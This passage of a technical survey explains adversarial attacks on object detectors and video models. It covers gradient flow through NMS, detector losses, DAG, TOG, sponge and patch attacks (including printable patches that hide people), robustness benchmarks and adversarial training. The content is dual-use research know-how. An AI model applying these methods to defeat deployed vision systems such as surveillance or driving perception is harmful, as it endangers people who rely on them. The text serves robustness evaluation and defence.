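5. The detector discards scores of 0.05 or less, runs NMS again and keeps at most 100 detections.

With the 90 class labels of the usual training set, step 4 can produce 90,000 scored boxes, and step 5 keeps at most 100 of them.

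Part of the gradient stops between the two stages. The proposal code in Debian's *rpn.py* detaches the box adjustments and objectness scores before it chooses proposals because, according to a comment in the code, Faster R-CNN doesn't backpropagate through them. Gradients from a final class score can still reach the pixels through the features inside the proposal. But backpropagation treats the proposal's position as fixed, so the gradient doesn't account for how a pixel change would move or remove the proposal.

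Objectness also has limited influence in this detector. The default threshold for proposals is zero, so objectness only ranks them, and the final scores come entirely from the second stage. Lowering the objectness of an object's proposals removes the object only if enough other proposals then rank above them.

One-stage detectors such as SSD and the YOLO family predict boxes and classes in a single pass. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidates for a 416 by 416 pixel image. It multiplies objectness by class probability to get the final score, so lowering objectness directly weakens a detection. YOLOv11 has no separate objectness score, so an attacker has to target its class scores instead.

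*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) also counts DETR as a one-stage detector, although its design is quite different. DETR is a transformer with a fixed number of slots, usually 100, called queries. Each query outputs one box and either a class or "no object". Training penalizes duplicate detections of the same object, so DETR needs no NMS.

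| | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | up to 1,000 proposals | 10,647 at 416 by 416 | usually 100 queries |
| Proposal selection | yes, with gradients detached | none | none |
| Matching to true boxes, in training | by overlap, once per stage | by position and overlap | one query per object |
| Score threshold | yes | yes | yes, if the user sets one |
| NMS | once per stage | once | none |

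### What selection does to the gradient

PyTorch's *nms* defines NMS using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The function goes through the boxes from the highest score down and removes any whose IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds a threshold. It returns the integer indices of the remaining boxes, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.ops.boxes*.

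Those positions have no useful derivative, but the scores and coordinates stored there do. The second-stage code in Debian's *roi_heads.py* uses the positions to pick entries from the candidate list. Picking an entry passes its gradient back unchanged and gives every other candidate a gradient of zero. Selection therefore loses less of the gradient than rounding, which blocks all of it. An attack on the final list gets a gradient for the detections in it, but no information about which other detections could appear.

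Suppose two candidates for the same object are [0, 0, 10, 10] with a score of 0.90 and [1, 0, 11, 10] with a score of 0.85. The boxes share an area of 90 and together cover 110, so their IoU is 0.82. With the default threshold of 0.5, NMS drops the second box, so its score gets no gradient.

An attacker who targets only the reported score will lower the first box's score. Once that falls to 0.80, NMS keeps the second box, which scores 0.85, and drops the first. The detector still reports the object, and would do so even if the first box's score fell to zero. The reported score is the maximum of the two, so the attack has the same problem that made Carlini and Wagner's early ℓ∞ search oscillate.

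In practice, the two boxes depend on nearly the same pixels, so a step against one usually weakens the other. An attack through NMS can therefore succeed, but it is inefficient when dozens of candidate boxes cover one object and only one of them contributes to each step.

The remedy is to attack the candidates before NMS. For example, the attacker can lower

$$L = -\sum_i \log(1 - s_i)$$

over the scores $s_i$ of all candidates for the object. If each score is a sigmoid of a logit, the derivative of $L$ with respect to that logit is simply $s_i$. The two boxes then get gradients of 0.90 and 0.85. If the sum included only the boxes that survive NMS, the gradients would be 0.90 and 0.

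The score threshold causes a similar problem. A candidate with a score of 0.04 needs only a small increase to appear in torchvision's output, but an attacker trying to create a false detection gets no gradient for it because it isn't in the final list. An attacker trying to hide an object loses the gradient as soon as the last detection falls to 0.05, which leaves the perturbation with almost no margin below the threshold.

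The gradient through NMS also doesn't reflect how moving a box can change which boxes are kept. Two 10-by-10 boxes offset sideways by $d$ have an IoU of $(10-d)/(10+d)$. When $d$ exceeds 3.33, the IoU falls below the 0.5 threshold and NMS keeps both boxes, so one object becomes two detections.

An attacker can also loosen NMS while computing gradients. Chow and colleagues describe an attack that raises the proposal network's threshold to 0.90, which would keep both boxes in the example. This is legitimate as long as the attacker tests the result on the detector with its normal settings.

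Torchvision runs the final NMS separately for each class, which makes changing a label harder than it is on a classifier. If the attack changes one of two overlapping boxes from "dog" to "cat", NMS no longer compares them and the detector reports both animals. A single proposal with a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog can also produce both labels, because the code treats every class score as a separate detection. A classifier is wrong as soon as another class has the highest score, but this detector keeps reporting the correct class until its score falls to 0.05 or another filtering step removes it.

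### The losses and the matching behind them

Detectors train on up to three kinds of loss. In the form that Winter and colleagues give, slightly condensed, they are

$$L_{cls} = -\sum_{i \in O} \log p_i$$

$$L_{box} = \sum_{i \in O} \sum_{j=1}^{4} h(b_{ij} - \hat b_{ij}), \qquad h(z) = \begin{cases} z^2/2 & |z| < 1 \\ |z| - 1/2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$L_{obj} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ o_i \log \hat o_i + (1 - o_i) \log(1 - \hat o_i) \big]$$

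Here $O$ is the set of candidates matched to true objects, $p_i$ is the probability of the correct class, and $b_{ij}$ and $\hat b_{ij}$ are the true and predicted values that describe the box. The objectness loss covers all $N$ candidates, where $o_i$ is 1 if the candidate matches an object and 0 otherwise, and $\hat o_i$ is the predicted objectness.

Torchvision's Faster R-CNN has four losses, because it predicts boxes in both stages:

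| Name in torchvision | Stage | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| `loss_objectness` | proposals | mistaking objects for background, or the reverse |
| `loss_rpn_box_reg` | proposals | errors in the boxes of matched anchors |
| `loss_classifier` | second | wrong classes, with background as one of the classes |
| `loss_box_reg` | second | errors in the boxes of matched proposals |

Before computing any of these, the code matches candidates to objects. By default, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.7, and as background if the IoU is below 0.3. Most anchors in between do not contribute to the losses. The second stage uses a single cut-off of 0.5. If [0, 0, 10, 10] were the true box in the earlier example, [1, 0, 11, 10] would count as a match in both stages.

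Matching is discrete, like NMS, and gradient computation holds its result fixed. The anchors don't depend on the pixels, so their matches stay the same throughout an attack. Second-stage proposals move as the pixels change, so their matches can change between steps.

DETR matches each true object to one query, choosing the assignment with the lowest total cost. If the attack ruins the matched query's prediction, another query may fit the object better and be matched to it instead, and the loss can then fall sharply. The attacker faces the same difficulty as with the two overlapping boxes, although DETR has no NMS.

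The derivative of the box loss is zero when the predicted box is exactly right, so an attack on an accurate detector starts with little gradient from this loss. The same happens if the attacker uses the detector's own predictions as the true boxes, which is common when no annotations exist. In that case, the attacker should first discard low-scoring predictions, because the default list includes every prediction that scores above 0.05.

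### Why a classifier attack doesn't run unchanged

The PGD update rule can be used to attack object detectors, but the difficulty is getting a suitable gradient to put into it. Chow and colleagues write that attack techniques for image classifiers "are not applicable to attacking deep object detectors". This is too strong if it refers to the update rule, because their own attacks use the same update as PGD.

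A classifier attack takes one class number per image as its label, while a detector's loss needs a list of boxes and a class for each. The box format also varies by framework. According to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.object_detection*, the toolbox's PyTorch detectors use the order x1, y1, x2, y2, in pixels. Its TensorFlow version of Faster R-CNN uses y1, x1, y2, x2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its class numbers are lower by one. In an image of 200 by 200 pixels, the PyTorch box [20, 50, 120, 90] is [0.25, 0.1, 0.45, 0.6] in TensorFlow. The `standardise_output` setting converts between the two formats, but it is off by default. An attack given labels in the wrong format may still run but compute its loss for objects that aren't there.

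The documentation for HEART, an extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, gives the order of box coordinates as y1, x1, y2, x2, but HEART builds on the toolbox's PyTorch detector, which uses x1, y1, x2, y2. The two orders are easy to confuse, so it helps to check which one applies on an image with one wide, flat object.

FGSM and PGD also need a single number to differentiate, but a detector has several losses. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's `attack_losses` setting lists the losses to add together. Its default for PyTorch detectors is the four torchvision losses in the table above. HEART's example for DETR uses `loss_ce`, `loss_bbox` and `loss_giou`, which cover the class, the box coordinates and the overlap between boxes. The toolbox's documentation lists the same four Faster R-CNN losses as the default for its YOLO class, even though YOLO has no proposal network. Users therefore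 have to check which losses their model returns.

When an attack uses the unweighted sum of a detector's losses, one loss can determine the attack's direction. If the gradient at a pixel is +0.5 for the classification loss and −0.8 for the box loss, the gradient of the sum is −0.3. FGSM then lowers the pixel, which reduces the classification loss. The `compute_losses` method returns each loss separately, so an evaluator can see which losses the attack raises.

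#### Training mode and inference mode

Torchvision's detectors return losses only in training mode, where they take images and true boxes as input. In inference mode, they return boxes, classes and scores, and compute no losses even if the user supplies true boxes. An attacker who wants the standard losses therefore has to run the model in training mode.

This has an advantage, because the second-stage losses come before the final threshold and NMS. Proposal selection still runs, with its own NMS. But training mode also changes the calculation in ways that have nothing to do with the loss:

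- It allows up to 2,000 proposals instead of 1,000.
- It adds the true boxes to the proposals, so the second stage always examines the right place, even if the proposal network would have missed it.
- It computes the losses on a random sample of up to 256 anchors and 512 proposals per image, so the gradient can vary between runs on the same image.

The attack therefore optimises against a slightly different model from the one in use. Averaging over several runs reduces the sampling noise, but only a test in inference mode shows whether the attack works.

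Training mode can also change how dropout and batch normalisation behave. In Torchvision's Faster R-CNN with a pretrained ResNet-50, batch normalisation behaves the same in both modes because its layers use fixed statistics. For other models, the attacker can switch the whole detector to training mode and then return the dropout and batch normalisation layers to inference mode. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for example, has separate switches for these layers.

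PyTorch's `eval` changes how the model behaves but doesn't turn gradients off, and torchvision's final scores remain differentiable after it. Gradients are lost when code runs the model inside `torch.no_grad` or `torch.inference_mode`, as many ready-made prediction functions do to save memory. Setting `requires_grad` on the image beforehand doesn't help, because PyTorch doesn't record the calculation inside either block. Some prediction functions also convert the results to NumPy arrays, which carry no gradients. The attacker has to bypass the prediction function and call the network directly.

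### One system, three losses

Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, had to solve these problems for three detectors at once. Their system optimises the surface texture of objects in simulated street scenes, using FGSM, PGD and two other attacks. The attack methods stay the same across detectors, but each detector has its own loss:

| Detector | Loss |
|---|---|
| DETR | cross-entropy for the query with the highest probability of the object's class |
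| YOLOv11 | binary cross-entropy for the best candidate |
| Faster R-CNN | sum of the four losses, in training mode |

The first two losses avoid NMS, but choosing only the best candidate brings back the same problem. In the example with two boxes, the loss would act only on the box at 0.90 until the one at 0.85 outranked it. The system chooses again at every step, so it can eventually suppress both, but FGSM makes only one pass over the texture, which leaves little chance to correct the result. A sum over all strong candidates would use more of the available information.

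Across 86 simulated set-ups, the attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against Faster R-CNN, 48% against DETR and 38% against YOLOv11. Phute and colleagues found no significant difference between the detectors and drew no conclusion from their ranking. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret because the loss changed along with the architecture, so the attacks could have succeeded least often against YOLOv11 simply because its loss suited them least.

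### Why mAP can't be the loss

Phute and colleagues measure success by mean average precision (mAP), but they don't differentiate it. The evaluator ranks all detections of a class by score, usually across the whole dataset, and marks each one as correct if it matches a true box closely enough. Calculating precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found) at each point down the ranking gives a curve. Average precision summarises this curve, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the classes.

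Average precision depends only on the order of the detection scores. Suppose a dataset contains one dog, which the detector finds with a score of 0.90, and the detector also reports a false dog elsewhere with a score of 0.40. The correct detection ranks first, so average precision is 1. An attack can lower its score to 0.41 without changing this. Just below 0.40, the false detection ranks first and average precision drops to 0.5. It stays at 0.5 until the correct detection's score falls to 0.05, when the detector discards it and average precision drops to 0.

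The boxes affect mAP in jumps too. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a 10-by-10 box that is 3 pixels away from the true position has an IoU of 0.54, and the detection still counts as correct. At 3.4 pixels the IoU is 0.49 and the detection counts as an error. Between jumps, mAP is constant and its gradient is zero, as it is for a classifier that returns only a label.

An attack therefore has to raise a smooth loss instead, which may not lower mAP. Moving every box 3 pixels would raise the box loss but leave mAP at this threshold unchanged, so a higher loss doesn't prove that the attack has worked. The gradient may still have been useful if mAP is unchanged, because the scores may have fallen a long way without changing their order.

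## Attack objectives for object detectors

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, and an attacker needs a loss that matches the failure they want. Winter and colleagues sort attacks by outcome, including these five:

| Failure | Result | What the attack changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | the box stays but the label changes | classification loss |
| Missing object | no detection covers the object | objectness, or class scores in detectors without it |
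| Invented object | a box appears where there is nothing | the same scores, in the opposite direction |
| Shifted box | the label is right but the box is misplaced | box loss, or the scores of badly placed candidates |
| Slower inference | the detector takes longer to respond | the number and overlap of the boxes that enter NMS |

An untargeted attack usually raises several losses together and accepts any error.

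An attacker can shift a box without using the box loss. ShiftAttack (2024) raises the scores of badly placed candidates so that NMS keeps them and deletes better ones. Suppose an object is 10 pixels wide, and the best candidate is one pixel too far right and another is four. If the attack gives the second candidate the higher score, NMS deletes the first, because their IoU is 0.54. The remaining box has an IoU of only 0.43 with the object and counts as an error. This wouldn't work if the best candidate matched the object exactly and the evaluator used the same threshold as NMS, because any box that overlapped the best candidate enough for NMS to delete it would also overlap the object enough to count as correct.

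### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treat detection as many classification problems in one image, one per proposal. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), aims to give every proposal the wrong class. It picks a random wrong label $y'_n$ for each proposal $n$ with true label $y_n$, then lowers the gap between the two logits:

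$$L(x) = \sum_{n \in A} \big[z_{n,y_n}(x) - z_{n,y'_n}(x)\big], \qquad x^{m+1} = x^m - \gamma\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x^m)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^m)\|_\infty}$$

The set $A$ contains the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly. The attack updates $A$ at every step and stops when $A$ is empty or after 150 steps. Because the loss uses logits, a saturated softmax can't block the gradient.

DAG has no epsilon. At each step, the pixel value with the largest derivative changes by the step size $\gamma$, which is 0.5 grey levels, and the others change in proportion to their derivatives. FGSM and PGD instead change every value by the same amount. In principle, 150 steps of DAG could change a value by 75 grey levels, but the largest change that Chow and colleagues measured was about six.

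The detector generates new proposals for the altered image, and it may classify these correctly even if it misclassifies all the original ones. Xie and colleagues therefore raise the NMS threshold in the proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90 during the attack, which increases the average number of proposals from about 300 to 3,000. They keep the proposals that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and for which the detector's score for that object's class is above 0.1. With proposals this dense, a new one is likely to lie within a few pixels of one that the detector already misclassifies. The attack became stronger as they raised the threshold.

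They tested DAG with Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 object classes:

| Backbone | Training data | mAP without attack | mAP with DAG | mAP with shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 | 58.70% | 3.61% | 58.33% |
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07% | 1.95% | 60.94% |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07% | 3.36% | 71.97% |

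The last column is a control. Shuffling the perturbation's rows and columns keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern, and the detector then works almost normally.

The root-mean-square perturbation works out to between 0.22 and 0.40 grey levels per value, small enough that rounding to whole levels when saving the images could have undone part of the attack. Xie and colleagues clip the result to the range from 0 to 255 but do not mention rounding.

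Chow and colleagues say that DAG works directly only on two-stage detectors because it changes a setting of the proposal network. This limit comes from how DAG collects its targets. The update itself requires only class scores, and Xie and colleagues also used DAG on segmentation networks, which classify every pixel and have no proposals. An attacker could apply the same loss to a one-stage detector's candidates.

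### TOG

TOG, short for targeted objectness gradient, is a family of attacks that Chow and colleagues built on a single update. The update is PGD with a detector's loss. The attacker chooses the failure by changing the list of objects given to the loss and the direction of the step:

| Failure | Loss | Objects given to the loss | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | objectness, box and class | the true objects | up |
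| Missing object | objectness | an empty list | down |
| Invented object | objectness | an empty list | up |
| Wrong class | objectness, box and class | the same boxes with new labels | down |

With an empty list, the objectness loss becomes $-\sum_i \log(1 - \hat o_i)$, the same form as the loss over all candidates in the last section, so the strongest candidates again get the largest gradients. This suits an attack that hides objects. When an attack tries to invent objects instead, a candidate in an empty sky with an objectness of 0.001 contributes almost nothing to the loss, but the pixels around it still move by a full step because the update uses only the gradient's sign.

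Chow and colleagues ran TOG on VOC with an ℓ∞ epsilon of 0.031, or about 8/255. These are the mAP figures, with the class that the detector considered least likely as the target in the last column:

| Detector | No attack | Any error | Missing | Invented | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.43% | 0.56% | 0.32% | 0.25% | 2.80% |
| SSD512 | 79.83% | 0.74% | 6.23% | 0.50% | 1.20% |
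| Faster R-CNN | 67.37% | 2.64% | 0.14% | 1.24% | 1.44% |

Results were similar on COCO, a larger set of everyday photographs, where the untargeted attack reduced YOLOv3 from 54.16% to 3.52%.

The low mAP in every column doesn't show which failure occurred, so Chow and colleagues also counted detections. The count fell sharply under the attack that hides objects, rose sharply under the one that adds false objects, and barely changed under the one that alters only labels.

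On the same Faster R-CNN, DAG reduced mAP to 3.56%, slightly higher than the result for untargeted TOG. DAG's largest pixel change was smaller (0.024) and its ℓ2 perturbation was about 29 times smaller, but it took 7.99 seconds per image, compared with 1.68 for TOG. Neither attack is clearly stronger, because they differed in both distortion and time.

Winter and colleagues later tested the attacks on TOG's own YOLOv3. The untargeted version again reduced mAP to almost nothing (1.88%), but the versions that hide and invent objects left it at 17.22% and 37.09%, respectively, far above the original figures. The reason for the gap is unclear.

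### Attacks on the boxes that enter NMS

NMS deletes duplicate boxes because they overlap, so an attacker can create false detections by removing the overlap. According to Winter and colleagues, Daedalus (2021) does this by shrinking the boxes. The two 10-by-10 boxes from the last section, offset by one pixel, have an IoU of 0.82. If both shrink to 2 by 2 around their original centres, the IoU falls to 0.33 and NMS keeps both. Doing this to many candidates fills the image with tiny detections. The Daedalus paper reports tests on YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet (another one-stage detector) with COCO, and measures the perturbation in ℓ0 and ℓ2, so it has no ℓ∞ epsilon to compare with TOG's.

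Phantom Sponges (2023) also sends extra boxes into NMS, but it aims to slow the detector down while preserving the true detections. Its loss rewards more boxes and less overlap between them. If NMS deletes nothing, it has to compare every pair of boxes, which means 190 comparisons for 20 boxes but about 57 million for all 10,647 of YOLOv3's candidates. DETR has no NMS, so the attack can't slow it down this way.

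The attacker trains one universal perturbation in advance on a YOLO model. In the test by Winter and colleagues, its largest pixel change averaged 90 grey levels, and it lowered YOLOv3's mAP on VOC 2007 from 75.8% to 63.7%. The attack may still have succeeded despite this small fall, because it is designed to keep the correct boxes and mAP doesn't measure delay.

### Patches

A patch attack changes one region of the image as much as it likes and leaves the rest alone. The region's size and shape replace epsilon as the limit. If $p$ is the patch, $t$ a random position and view, and $m_t$ a mask that is 1 where the patch lands and 0 elsewhere, the attacker solves

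$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L\big((1 - m_t)\odot x + m_t \odot t(p)\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ falls as the detector gets closer to the chosen failure. The gradient goes only to the patch, and EOT averages it over images, positions and views. Without this averaging, the patch may work only in the place where the attacker trained it. The patch's pixels still have to stay within the valid range, and a printed patch must also survive changes in lighting and viewing angle.

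Chow and colleagues describe DPatch (2018), which makes the detector report an object at the patch or at a random position. The patch covers an area such as 40 by 40 pixels, less than 1% of a 416 by 416 image. Thys and colleagues (2019) made a printable patch that hides people from YOLOv2. A patch can hide an object without touching it, because detectors also use the surroundings. Winter and colleagues cite a 2020 attack on YOLOv2 that works this way.

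Reported drops in mAP for patches don't belong in the same ranking as those for TOG or DAG. A patch is visible by design, and a plain grey square of the same size would also lower mAP if it covered the object. An evaluator can measure the effect of covering the object separately by testing the plain square, much as Xie and colleagues tested shuffled perturbations.

### The benchmark by Winter and colleagues

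Winter and colleagues argue that published results on detector attacks are almost impossible to compare, because papers use different datasets, measures of success and limits on the perturbation. Their 2026 benchmark runs the same tests on four attacks. It leaves out patch and physical attacks, and it includes no recent attack that hides objects because none had public code.

| Attack | Aim | Method | Time per image |
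|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | wrong class | uses the context of objects and several surrogate models | 84 s |
| EBAD | wrong class | combines surrogates and adjusts their weights by querying a victim model's loss | 17 s |
| OSFD | any error | distorts features inside a surrogate | 44 s |
| Phantom Sponges | invented objects, delay | one perturbation for all images | none after training |

#### Separating location from class

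The benchmark adds two measures to mAP. APloc merges all classes into one before computing average precision, so a dog labelled as a cat still counts as correct if the box is right. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the fraction of all true objects whose highest-scoring well-placed detection has the correct class.

Localisation failures can affect CSR, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. An object that the detector misses stays in the denominator, so an attack that hid every object would reduce CSR to zero without changing any labels.

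The two measures still help identify the type of damage. Against YOLOv3, EBAD with an epsilon of 30 grey levels reduced CSR by 51.0% but APloc by only 19.5%, as expected from an attack on labels. OSFD reduced APloc from 79.6% to 5.2%, although the detector still found and correctly labelled 25.6% of the objects. False detections must have ranked above many of the correct ones for APloc to be so low.

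#### Measuring the cost of an attack

Epsilon means something different in each attack. In EBAD, it limits the total change to any pixel, but in CAA it limits the change at each step, and with an epsilon of 30, the largest change averaged 56 grey levels. In OSFD with an epsilon of 5, the largest change was 7.

The benchmark therefore measures the finished images with ℓ2 and LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity, where a higher score means a more visible change:

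| Attack | Largest change (grey levels) | ℓ2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, epsilon 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, epsilon 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 |
| CAA, epsilon 30 | 56 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

Winter and colleagues use OSFD as their clearest evidence that ℓ∞ is a poor guide to visibility, because it has the lowest ℓ∞ but a higher LPIPS than EBAD at 10. The comparison is flawed because OSFD resizes images during the attack, and they measured ℓ∞ before resizing the images back but ℓ2 and LPIPS afterwards. A typical VOC image of 500 by 375 pixels has 562,500 colour values, so an ℓ∞ of 7 allows an ℓ2 of at most 5,250. The measured ℓ2 of 8,256 must therefore include distortion from resizing, which probably raised LPIPS too. Their broader point, that perturbations with the same epsilon can look very different, doesn't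 depend on this example.

### Transfer to transformer-based detectors

The seven detectors all trained on COCO and faced attacked images from the VOC 2007 test set. CAA and EBAD used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, so only the other five rows show transfer for those attacks. The figures after the first column of mAP are relative falls, with an epsilon of 30 for CAA and EBAD:

| Detector | Backbone | mAP without attack | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
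|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | convolutional | 75.8% | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | convolutional | 79.3% | 95.7% | 72.5% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| FCOS | convolutional | 78.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| DETR | convolutional | 80.3% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| YOLOX | convolutional | 87.5% | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T transformer | 86.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 99.4% |
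| DINO | Swin-L transformer | 89.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 40.2% |

Phantom Sponges lowered mAP by 2.3% on DINO and by 11% to 19% on the others.

The results from Winter and colleagues show that modern attacks transfer poorly to DINO, but they do not support the paper's broader conclusion that this holds for transformer-based detectors in general. OSFD reduced mAP by about 90% for DETR, which uses a transformer after its convolutional backbone, and by 85.5% for Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone when the attack was generated on YOLOv3. YOLOX, which has no transformer, lost less mAP than Mask R-CNN to CAA and EBAD. Resistance to those two attacks follows a detector's accuracy on clean images at least as closely as its architecture.

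Poor transfer could also reflect a poor match between the surrogate and the target. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that DINO and YOLOX were never used as surrogates, which may partly explain the two detectors' good results. Using Mask R-CNN instead of Faster R-CNN as the surrogate for OSFD raised DINO's loss from 15.4% to 40.2%. Mask R-CNN and DINO both have Swin backbones, though of different sizes, so the match probably helped.

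Other transfer tests show how little a failure can mean:

- TOG reduced its own YOLOv3 to an mAP of 1.88%, but the same images left another implementation of YOLOv3 at 59.47%. That second model wasn't robust, since OSFD removed 91.3% of its mAP.
- In the tests by Chow and colleagues, TOG images made on SSD512 reduced Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 35.98%. In the other direction, SSD512 fell only from 79.83% to 78.09%, although direct TOG reduced it to 0.74%.
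- Xie and colleagues added together DAG perturbations from two detectors and two segmentation networks. On 110 images, the sum reduced R-FCN, a detector that had played no part in making them, from 80.20% to 64.52%. The best single perturbation left it at 73.86%.

In each case, the result depended heavily on the source of the attack, while the target's weaknesses stayed the same.

Direct attacks give stronger evidence. OSFD removed 99.4% of the mAP of the Mask R-CNN it was made on, which has a transformer backbone. AFOG (2025), an attack designed for transformer-based detectors, reduced DETR's mAP to 13.23% with an ℓ∞ limit of 30 grey levels. That limit is nearly four times the usual one, so the result is little evidence about smaller perturbations. The benchmark includes no direct attack on DINO, so DINO's small mAP losses don't establish that it is robust.

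The AFOG result depended on image size. When Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, DETR's mAP rose to 66.56%. They treat this as a weakness of the attack and excluded it from the benchmark. The weakness matters to an attacker who has to upload a file, but DETR was still vulnerable at the size where the attack ran. An attacker could include the resizing step in the model under attack, as with the classifiers in the section on pixel scales. TOG was also sensitive to size, though less so: YOLOv3's mAP on its images was 0.56% at the original 416 by 416 pixels and 25.26% after they were shrunk to 352 by 352.

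### Training on a mix of attacks

Winter and colleagues then fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked images from VOC 2007. These are some of the mAP figures for YOLOv3:

| Fine-tuned on | No attack | CAA, epsilon 30 | EBAD, epsilon 50 | OSFD from YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8% | 6.0% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Clean images | 75.8% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 8.3% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
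| EBAD, epsilon 50 | 68.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 69.6% | 64.8% | 68.9% |

The mix in the last row worked best overall. It nearly matched each single attack on that attack's own images, beat both on CAA, and lowered mAP on clean images by less than three points. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different aims, since OSFD disrupts both boxes and classes while EBAD changes labels. On Faster R-CNN, switching from OSFD alone to the mix raised mAP against EBAD from 51.5% to 62.1% and lowered it against OSFD made on that detector from 67.4% to 65.8%.

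Replacing attacked training images with clean ones usually hurt performance under attack more than it helped performance on clean images. When CAA images made up a quarter of the training set instead of all of it, YOLOv3 gained two points on clean images but fell from 53.0% to 23.0% against OSFD.

These figures probably overstate robustness. The detector trained on the mix scored 73.7% on CAA images with an epsilon of 10, slightly more than on clean images, but an attack computed against the fine-tuned detector should not improve its accuracy. The test images most likely came from attacks on the original models, in which case the results measure resistance to old adversarial examples. Attacking the fine-tuned weights directly would be a harder test.

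### Success rates and falls in mAP

For a classifier, an attack's success rate is usually the share of images that end up with a wrong label. A fall in a detector's mAP can't be read as a success rate, because different kinds of error can cause the same fall. Suppose a detector correctly finds all ten dogs in a dataset, giving an average precision of 1. If an attack hides five of them and adds no false detections, average precision falls to 0.5. It also falls to 0.5 if the detector still finds all ten dogs but reports ten false ones with higher scores.

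Success rates for attacks on detectors are hard to compare because each attack defines success differently. Chow and colleagues count hidden objects for one version of TOG, but for the version that invents objects they count images with more detections than before, so one extra box is enough. EBAD requires the target label on a box with an IoU above 0.3, while other attacks use 0.5. The definition also affects the success rate of a single attack. When TOG aimed for the least likely class, fewer than 80% of objects received that label, but nearly all received some wrong label.

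CSR is the closest counterpart to a classifier's robust accuracy because it counts true objects one at a time. But it doesn't count false detections, so an attack could fill every image with them without changing CSR.

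## Attacks on video models

A video model receives its input as an array with four dimensions: frames, height, width and colour channels. C3D, an early network for recognising actions, takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels with three channels, which makes 602,112 values. FGSM and PGD can update such an array without any change, because they treat each value separately. The loss, however, depends on the task:

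| Task | Output | Loss to raise | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a clip | one label for all frames | cross-entropy for the true label | share of clips with a wrong label |
| Detecting objects frame by frame | boxes, classes and scores in each frame | detector losses, summed over frames | fall in mAP, or objects missed |
| Tracking | a box and a lasting identity for each object | error in the boxes, or cost of the correct matches | lost objects and swapped identities |

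An attack on a frame-by-frame detector is a series of separate image attacks, because no frame affects the output for another. A video classifier combines the frames to predict a single label, so the gradient of its loss reaches all of them. To handle long videos, *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, splits each video into clips, scores every clip and combines the results into one label. If the scores are combined by averaging the logits, the gradient reaches every clip. A majority vote over the clips' labels has a derivative of zero, so the attacker has to sum the clips' losses instead.

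Backpropagation also has to keep the activations for all frames in memory at once. The first layer of C3D has 64 filters and leaves the frames at full size, so its output alone takes about 51 megabytes per clip, compared with 3.2 megabytes for a single frame.

### Frames that the model never sees

Most video models process only a few sampled frames. The gradient is zero for all other frames, so FGSM leaves them unchanged. If a model takes every tenth frame of a 160-frame video, starting with the first, the attack changes only frames 1, 11, 21 and so on. If the model later starts from frame 2, its input contains none of the perturbation.

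Knowing which frames a system samples can also reduce the number an attacker has to change. *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack on a Google video service that sampled only the first frame of every second. Changing one frame per second was enough, provided the attacker knew where the sampling started.

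Frame sampling is harder to predict in video-language models, which answer questions about a video in text. According to *CAVALRY-V* (2025), some take evenly spaced frames, while others select frames based on scene changes or a learned measure of importance. In the last two cases, the perturbation can change which frames the model selects. The gradient doesn't account for this, just as it doesn't account for changes in which boxes survive NMS.

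Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, tested a simple remedy. They divided each video into short segments and ran PGD on the first frame of each, about 30% of all frames, with an epsilon of 16 grey levels. The surrogate was BLIP-2, a model for single images and text. They then copied each perturbation to the rest of its segment. The success rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model got wrong after the attack:

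| Target model | Success, key frames only | Success, all frames | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 37.69% | 48.39% | 60.89% | 34.72% |
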